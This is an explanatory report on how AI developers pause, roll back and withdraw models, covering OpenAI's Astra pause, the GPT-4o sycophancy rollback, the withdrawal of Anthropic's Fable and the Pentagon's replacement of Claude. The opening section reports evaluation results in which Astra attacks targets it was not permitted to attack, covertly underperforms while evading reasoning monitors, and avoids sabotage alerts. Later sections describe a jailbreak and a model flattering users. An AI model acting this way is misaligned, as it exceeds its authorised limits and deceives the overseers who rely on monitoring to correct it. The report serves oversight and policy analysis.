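The closest thing to public evidence is Astra's system card, which OpenAI published six days after the restart. It covers the model OpenAI was releasing, not the later one that the large run was meant to produce. Many of the results are encouraging. OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July break-in, and planted a vulnerable service nearby that they had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. In a simulation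 of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, monitoring software flagged serious misbehavior by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where it appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500. Some of these actions resembled attacks on real software projects, such as using false identities to get malicious code accepted. AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that it was unclear how much this affected its behavior.

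Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It found low rates of misbehavior but did not consider them substantial evidence in either direction, partly because the testing period was short and partly because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI's tests also raised doubts about monitoring, one of the main safeguards the restart depended on. Researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that could read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100 percent for Sol. In a separate sabotage test, Astra could sometimes avoid the highest-priority alert, which triggers OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

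In these adversarial tests, OpenAI told the model to evade detection, and monitors did better when they could also see the model's actions. When researchers told Astra to attack the planted service, one such monitor caught every attack. But a model that deliberately underperforms is a particular problem for a pause based on a capability threshold, because if it hides its abilities during testing, the developer may never learn that it should have paused. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

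OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It wrote that it would not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment. That limit could become another trigger for a pause, but the system card gives no number for it.

### Did the pause satisfy the clause?

Before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra, critics were accusing it of ignoring the clause. Nolan (2026) interviewed several of them in late July about the models that had broken into Hugging Face, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased research model appeared to meet the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI would have Critical-level safeguards before going further. Peter Wildeford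 of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

The founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, also thought that the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading. But he acknowledged that the requirement for attacks "of all severity levels" could be read as calling for a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Astra later demonstrated something close to this in OpenAI's tests. That might explain why OpenAI designated Astra and not the earlier research model, though the company has not given this as its reason.

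OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold in July, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's safety committee. In August, it said it had assessed Sol at the High level. In September, it called Astra its first Critical model, which implied that the research model had not reached that level either, but its announcements about Astra did not explain why.

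OpenAI had been in a similar dispute in February, when the Midas Project claimed that it had broken its own commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model at the High level for hacking (Fortune, 2026). They disagreed about whether the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said these were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The framework includes that condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards. Where the wording is unclear, OpenAI acts on its own interpretation.

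It is first unclear when the clause began to apply to Astra. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, but it did not announce a firm conclusion until September 1. If only the firm conclusion counted, the clause would have had almost no effect, since the largest RL run had already restarted by then. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations, states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the clause applied from August 7.

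OpenAI appears to have accepted this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards in place, as its framework required. This is weaker than the clause because development would slow rather than halt, but stricter because the safeguards would have to be in place, not just specified.

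The case that OpenAI complied depends on the word "specified". To decide which Astra workloads to pause on August 7, the company must already have had requirements to compare them with. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, the condition for ending the halt was met almost as soon as the halt began. On that reading, OpenAI did more than the clause required by keeping each workload paused until it met the requirements in practice. A complete halt might also have delayed safety research that OpenAI needed.

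The argument that OpenAI did not follow its framework begins with the plain meaning of "halt further development", since some development of Astra continued. The controls OpenAI announced on August 7 were also general categories, and several of them, including isolation, encryption and monitoring, were already on the framework's list for the High level. OpenAI described the new versions as stricter but didn't say how strict they had to be, so an outsider cannot tell from the list whether the controls meet a Critical standard.

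OpenAI's later statements somewhat strengthen the case against. The clause requires the company to specify both safeguards and security controls. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the break-in and had started to implement them. It was still gathering evidence about what alignment its largest run would need. In September, it wrote that it had held back the larger runs while it "established higher bars" for safety and security. These statements suggest that part of the specification was unfinished on August 7. OpenAI did roughly what the clause requires for its largest run by waiting, but it continued smaller runs in the meantime.

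The partial pause therefore satisfied the clause if the August 7 security controls were enough to count as a Critical standard. If the standard also had to include alignment requirements, OpenAI probably resumed or continued some development too early. OpenAI did not quote the halt clause or explain how the pause met it in its announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1, so they do not settle the question.

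In those announcements, OpenAI also did not invoke the framework's exception for releases by other developers. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided that it publicly acknowledges doing so, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer.

### The promised rewrite

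OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the document dates from 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds it had set out. The company wanted the new version to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. It did not say when it would publish the revision or whether it would keep the halt clause.

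In 2025, OpenAI had expected the revision to come before it had a model at the Critical level, but it did not. OpenAI assessed Astra against the existing definition on September 1 and released it under the existing framework two days later.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* suggests how OpenAI might write a rule without the halt clause. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its highest level for hacking has almost the same definition as the Critical level, but the document contains no explicit duty to halt development. Instead, it lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This would give the company more discretion than a halt clause, though the document leaves the Preparedness Framework in force.

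In a statement on AI legislation, OpenAI urged governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Until such rules exist, the company can change the halt clause in its own policy through its ordinary procedure. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides.

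## Rolling back a model already in use: GPT-4o in April 2025

A developer that stops a model customers already use also has to decide what they will use instead. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI returned everyone to an earlier version within days. It explained the episode first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI kept testing new fixes throughout, so it rolled back the model without pausing development.

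### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it could validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

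OpenAI's first remedy, late on Sunday night, was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A developer can edit these in minutes because they are ordinary text, separate from the weights. The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of the old and new prompts, using copies that a hacker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". OpenAI said the new prompt removed much of the harm, but the change could not undo what the model had learned in training.

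On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started replacing the model itself. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. In an April 29 post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, "hopefully later today". OpenAI did not explain why free users came first in either of its two accounts of the incident.

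ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, yet this rollback took a tenth as long as the shutdown of a little-used research model in July 2026. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI knew exactly where the faulty version was running and had a replacement for it.

### Why OpenAI released the update, and what it changed

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new version with those of other users. None of the tests that the update had to pass measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

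The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because it also relied on whether users liked the answers.

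OpenAI responded by changing how it approves releases. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company committed to also blocking launches over behavior issues, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

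OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but nothing in the release process enforced them before these changes. The new rules covered only the decision to release a model. OpenAI did not say how bad a deployed model's behavior would have to be to require another rollback, or who could order one.

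### What a rollback needs

A developer can roll back a model only if it has kept an earlier version that it can put back into service. Storing the weights is cheap, but the developer also needs the matching system prompt, filters and software, and enough machines to handle the traffic. OpenAI was in a good position in 2025 because the version it restored had been running in ChatGPT only days before. A version retired a year earlier might not work with newer features, and its safeguards might not withstand newer attacks.

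For a rollback to work, the earlier version must also be free of the problem. This was reasonable to expect with GPT-4o, since a single update had made the sycophancy much worse. But a dangerous ability that has grown over several generations may already be present in the previous model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes a procedure for handling deployed models that turn out to be dangerous, suggests that a developer unsure whether reverting would help could withdraw one or more previous versions as well.

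They also recommended that developers agree on fallbacks in advance with customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. The fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator.

### Measures short of withdrawal

A developer can often reduce the danger without replacing the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out four kinds of restriction, which a developer can combine:

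| Type of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| By user | Block certain people or groups, or serve only those on an approved list |
| By rate | Cap the number of prompts per hour, of users, or of applications built on the model |
| By capability | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can process at once, or stop customers from training it further |
| By use | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or limit the tools the model can operate |

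In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to an approved list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. They thought that some restrictions should take effect automatically, because a filter that waits for a person to decide would let the dangerous text through.

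Developers have since used most of these. In 2026, Anthropic applied a limit by user when it cut off a global telecom company's access to Mythos, a model highly skilled at hacking. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House believed that the customer had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also restricts models by capability and use with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs. Its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and the company can adjust how cautious the classifiers are. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking features are of the same type.

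Some developers impose the limits before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google did this in September 2026 by withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, from the general public.

Rate limits are harder to find as a safety measure. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, but the company presented this as a subscription term.

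A developer can limit access for particular users only if it knows who they are. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a developer can identify its paying customers more easily than people who reach the model through another company's application. Because of this difficulty, a June 2026 order about some of Anthropic's users led to a withdrawal for all of them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

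Anthropic released the two models, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed its safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

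Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day, Friday, June 12. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to remove both models because of a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m., it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model.

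*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off everyone's access to Fable by about 10 p.m., but its other models stayed available. The directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. According to Fortune (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

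Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who likewise thought the government had overreacted.

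The government's supporters objected mainly to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the company had refused to fix the jailbreak and had put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to The Hacker News (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused. The Hacker News also cites a Semafor report that officials acted because they feared a group linked to China had gained access. If that was the real concern, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not address it.

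Anthropic had the better case on the jailbreak itself, because withdrawing Fable did little to keep attackers from an ability they could get from other models. But Anthropic's tests came after the withdrawal. On June 12, the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

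On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often than before.

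A limit on the model's capabilities had thus replaced its full withdrawal, but it is unclear how much the classifier contributed to the government's decision to lift export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the classifier as the fix that ended the standoff, and notes that the Commerce Department's AI testing center reviewed the safeguards first. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, which included giving the government earlier access to new models and telling it promptly about significant jailbreaks. Neither measure identifies foreign users, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear how Anthropic had resolved that concern.

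Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It did not say what score would justify withdrawing a model.

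### Users' attachment to a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained, some because they had grown attached to the older model's personality, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. The case shows that complaints can lead a developer to reverse a withdrawal quickly. It is only indirect evidence about withdrawals on safety grounds, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product.

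The April rollback was easier in this respect because the faulty update was only days old and users got back a version they knew. By August, people had been using GPT-4o for 15 months. Users can also become attached to a particular version of a product. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality.

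The sycophancy that makes a model harmful can also make people like it. Users in the A/B test liked the update that OpenAI withdrew a few days after releasing it. Users' complaints about losing a model are therefore weak evidence that it was safe, although the distress or disruption they describe may be real.

Practical dependence has a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers built more on them. Fable had also been out for only three days, but its removal frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Contracts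 that require notice can make a quick withdrawal even harder.

### Why downloadable weights cannot be recalled

Rollbacks, restrictions and withdrawals work because the developer, or a partner under contract, runs the model and can refuse requests. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone who downloads them has a working copy they can run on their own machines without the developer's knowledge. The developer can take down its download page and change the license for later versions, but it cannot delete the copies people already have, which they can pass on to others.

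Replacing the published files with a safer version does not help much either, because users can keep the old one. The developer also cannot impose a filter afterwards, because filters and system prompts are separate from the weights and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Stolen weights present the same problem, which is one reason why keeping weights secure matters during a pause.

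A model that nobody can recall may also make other models less safe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use that model to devise attacks on the filters of a stronger model that its developer still controls. The developer cannot repair the filters fast enough and has to withdraw the stronger model from everyone.

Open models also limit what a withdrawal can achieve. Axios noted in June 2026 that Chinese developers were releasing open models that rivaled Claude Opus 4.8, which could reproduce everything in Amazon's report on Fable. Some of those open models could probably do the same, and a government order to Anthropic would not have removed them from use. A developer that publishes weights can prevent access to a dangerous model only before the first download.

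## Customers, cloud partners and chip contracts during a pause

When a developer pauses training, customers keep the models they already use, but withdrawing a model can break their software the same day. OpenAI's customers kept their models through its stops in the summer of 2026, while users of Claude Fable 5 lost theirs within hours. A developer may be paying for chips it isn't using during a training pause, and it may lose income from customers after a withdrawal. If the dangerous model is already on sale, the developer can face both.

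OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers provide access to a service and do not promise new models by a particular date. A customer therefore has no obvious claim if a pause delays a new model.

A long pause could still affect customers when the developer retires old models. OpenAI publishes a schedule that lists a recommended replacement for each model it plans to shut down. It has scheduled the original GPT-5 for removal from its API on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. If a pause delayed a replacement, the company would have to run the old model for longer or send customers to a less suitable one.

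### How much notice customers get

Developers and cloud companies routinely retire models, and they publish minimum notice periods so that customers can test a replacement. They also reserve the right to give less notice in an emergency. Microsoft, which resells models from OpenAI and other developers through its Foundry service, sets its own notice periods. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set a notice period for ending a customer's whole agreement, rather than for retiring one model.

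| What ends | Normal minimum notice | When it can be shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: generally available model | 6 months | Safety or compliance concerns |
| OpenAI: specialized variant or image model | 3 months | Safety or compliance concerns |
| OpenAI: preview model | Can be as little as 2 weeks | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Microsoft: generally available model | 60 days | Security or compliance issues |
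| Microsoft: preview model | 30 days | Security or compliance issues |
| Anthropic: a customer's whole agreement, without a breach | 30 days | At once if the law prohibits the service |

OpenAI's exception for "safety or compliance concerns" fits the withdrawal of a dangerous model almost exactly, and sets no minimum for such cases. Microsoft's exception covers models with "compliance or security issues". That would clearly include a model that attackers could use to reach customers' data, but it is less certain to include one that works as intended but is too good at designing weapons.

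Even the ordinary notice periods are not entirely firm. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in its API on January 14, 2027, with three months' notice. Both appear to be generally available models, which should get six months, and the schedule gives no safety reason for the shorter notice. A user complained in an October 30 thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

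When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained from it, on the same schedule. Customers cannot simply transfer that training to another model, so they have to repeat it, if the developer still offers fine-tuning, and test the new version.

### Models sold through a cloud partner

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the developer and the cloud company each control part of the withdrawal, and their schedules can differ. Microsoft set October 1, 2026 as the retirement date for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while OpenAI planned to keep serving it for three and a half months after that. In an emergency, the two would have to coordinate, or the model would remain available through one of them.

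Once Microsoft retires a model, every request to it returns an error. Microsoft automatically moves many customers to a replacement, region by region, but customers with reserved capacity must start the migration themselves. They can either have Microsoft shift their traffic over 20 to 30 minutes or set up the new model alongside the old one. If customers switch off automatic upgrades, their applications stop working when the model retires.

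This process is designed to move customers to a newer model. A safety withdrawal may instead require moving them to an older one, since the newest models may share the dangerous ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback in April 2025, for example, returned users to an earlier version. Going back would be particularly difficult in Microsoft's government clouds, which typically support only one version of a model at a time, except for a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives.

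Developers, in turn, depend on cloud companies. Anthropic may suspend its service to customers if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide that service.

### Suspension, refunds and liability

Suspension is faster than retirement because the contract stays in force while the customer loses access. Under its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or if it must do so to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". OpenAI must try to give notice first and keep the suspension narrow, but it can act without notice where necessary. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists three similar grounds in the version dated January 1, 2026, and summarizes the last as preventing harm.

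A security emergency, in the ordinary sense, would include customers using a model to break into computer systems. The phrase fits less easily when a model has caused no harm but has crossed a capability threshold in a test. An older document, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, would have fitted that case better because it allowed suspension to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to any third party.

Anthropic may suspend all or part of its service if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", that the law prohibits the service, or that providing it would cost materially more. The first ground may not cover a model that endangers outsiders, because it concerns risks to the service itself. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify customers and restore access, but it accepts no liability for their losses from a suspension.

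Customers are unlikely to get much money back under either company's terms. OpenAI's fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, and customers cannot cancel a minimum spending commitment. The May 2025 agreement promises to refund prepaid fees for unused services in one situation, when OpenAI ends the agreement because the service is likely to infringe somebody's intellectual property and there is no practical fix. The agreement makes no similar promise for a model withdrawn on safety grounds.

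Some customers prepay for credits, which they spend as they use the models. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow the company to suspend or terminate a customer's credits when it suspends or terminates the customer's use of the service. If OpenAI withdraws only one model, the customer can presumably spend the credits on the others.

An OpenAI customer can end its agreement if an update materially reduces what the service does. The customer must decide within five business days of being notified, then give 30 days' written notice. Any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately unless the customer ended the agreement for cause. To avoid that payment, a customer who left because OpenAI withdrew a model for safety reasons would have to argue that losing the model was sufficient cause.

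Developers also promise little about uptime in their standard terms. Anthropic provides its service "as available" and does not warrant that it will be uninterrupted, while OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Some large customers negotiate separate uptime guarantees, but the usual compensation is a credit toward future bills, which may be small compared with the cost of a broken product.

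Both companies also limit what a customer could win in a dispute by excluding lost profits and capping their total liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, which is the most predictable expense when a model becomes unavailable. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, but a customer would struggle to show either if the company had documented a genuine safety reason for the pause.

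### Would a withdrawal at short notice breach these terms?

Withdrawing a model for safety reasons probably would not breach the standard terms if the developer had evidence of the danger and told customers promptly. OpenAI's notice policy has an explicit safety exception. Anthropic's terms let customers use its services but do not require it to keep any particular model available, so it could withdraw one model and leave the rest running. Microsoft could use its emergency procedure, though a customer might dispute whether a dangerous capability counts as a security issue.

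Anthropic had clear contractual grounds for withdrawing Fable because it had received a government directive, and its terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits. Its grounds would have been less clear if it had withdrawn Fable voluntarily a few hours earlier, when officials first asked. In that case, it could have argued that the jailbreak was an attack on the service, or that it had never promised to keep Fable available.

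A hospital or bank that negotiates its own contract might insist on stricter terms, such as a minimum notice period with no safety exception, or a guaranteed fallback. Consumers have separate terms, and consumer law may give them rights that businesses lack. For most business customers, though, the contract does little to prevent a sudden withdrawal. Developers are deterred more by the risk that customers who lose a model without warning will move to a competitor and stay there.

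### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Contracts specify how much notice a developer must give, but not how long customers need to adapt. The US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 offers some evidence, although it resulted from a contract dispute rather than a safety pause. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft, explains that the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

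On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out existing systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to foreign suppliers. He initially barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to work on defense contracts.

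The deadline then moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) established from internal memos:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth | August 27 |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer | September 2 |
| April 2 | The chief information officer, in a second memo | September 29 |
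| May 21 | The Air Force, in an order to its own units | |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory, in a notice to contractors | September 1, after an inventory by August 1 |

Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days that the April memo allowed. The laboratory's notice came 98 days in. A contractor who first heard of the requirement on July 9 had 23 days to find every use of Claude and 54 days to remove it, although the laboratory had notified at least some contractors earlier.

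The inventory itself could be difficult, because software companies often build on one another's products. A contractor might be using Claude through an application that does not mention it. A developer withdrawing a model has the same difficulty identifying its indirect users.

Military commanders, as well as contractors, had to act. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

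### What replacement involved

A source close to Palantir, the defense software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, called installing a different model "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon then had the harder work of rebuilding each connection between the model and its other software and putting the replacement through security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there could take months.

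Users had to adapt too. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers need checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss those of its replacement. Those who had used Claude most and built their own workflows around it were most at risk. Customers suddenly moved to an older or less familiar model during a safety withdrawal would face the same risk, with less time to prepare.

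The department had relied on Claude alone for its classified work, which made replacing it harder. In mid-March, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The defense contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work, according to Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*.

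Under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September 10 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. He also called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for analyzing intelligence with Claude, had switched to other models months earlier. On October 6, a Korean report citing the BBC said the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because the model was part of so many systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

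The whole process had taken a little over seven months. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not affected operations and that the department was now using models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that users of Maven preferred the new models. Neither offered measurements, and both had an interest in presenting the change as painless, since Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and Palantir sells the software.

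The courts have disagreed about the designation. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The designation also rested on a second law, and an appeals court upheld it in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

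The transition took as long as seven months partly because Claude continued to work throughout, so units could keep using it while they tested a replacement. A safety withdrawal may give customers no such overlap. If Claude had become unavailable in February as quickly as Fable did in June, the department would have had no language model on its classified networks until it approved another. A customer that already has a second model installed and approved can avoid most of that gap.

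### What idle chips cost

Developers commit to paying for computing capacity long before they know whether they will need to pause. They rent much of it under contracts that can last for years and often require minimum payments whether or not they use the chips. If they own the chips, they have already spent the money, and the chips lose value as newer ones appear. Pausing a training run saves some electricity but does not cancel these costs.

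OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. If 100,000 chips sit idle for 14 days, the developer loses 33.6 million chip-hours.

At an assumed price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that is worth about $67 million to $101 million, or roughly $5 million to $7 million a day. OpenAI has not disclosed what its two-week pause cost, and these figures are not an estimate of it.

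The developer can reduce the loss by giving the chips other work, such as answering customers' requests, testing safeguards or monitoring other models. If it reassigns 80 percent of them to work worth half as much per hour as the training, it recovers 40 percent of the value (0.8 × 0.5), and the loss falls to between $40 million and $60 million. If the new work is worth as much as the training, the loss comes only from the 20 percent of chips still idle and falls to between $13 million and $20 million.

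How many chips a developer can reassign depends on how much of its work the pause covers. If it stops one run, it can move the chips to another. A company-wide pause leaves mainly serving customers and safety research, which may not be enough to occupy 100,000 chips. Security can also be an obstacle, as it was in August 2026, when OpenAI had to move paused workloads to more isolated environments before they could restart.

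### Delayed revenue and investors

For a successful developer, delaying a product may cost more than leaving chips idle. A two-week delay would reduce revenue by about $192 million for a model expected to add $5 billion a year, since two weeks is 3.8 percent of a year. Under the earlier assumptions, the delayed revenue exceeds the full cost of the idle chips if the model would add more than about $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion a year.

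This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because it counts lost revenue without subtracting what the developer saves by not running the new model for customers. Some sales are also only postponed. But models go out of date quickly, so a late release may have less time to earn money, and a competitor may win customers who would otherwise have waited. A pause that delays no release can cost little or no revenue, and the Astra release did not depend on the large run that OpenAI held back in August.

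Withdrawing a model affects revenue more directly, because customers stop paying for it at once unless they accept a substitute. In 2023, Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

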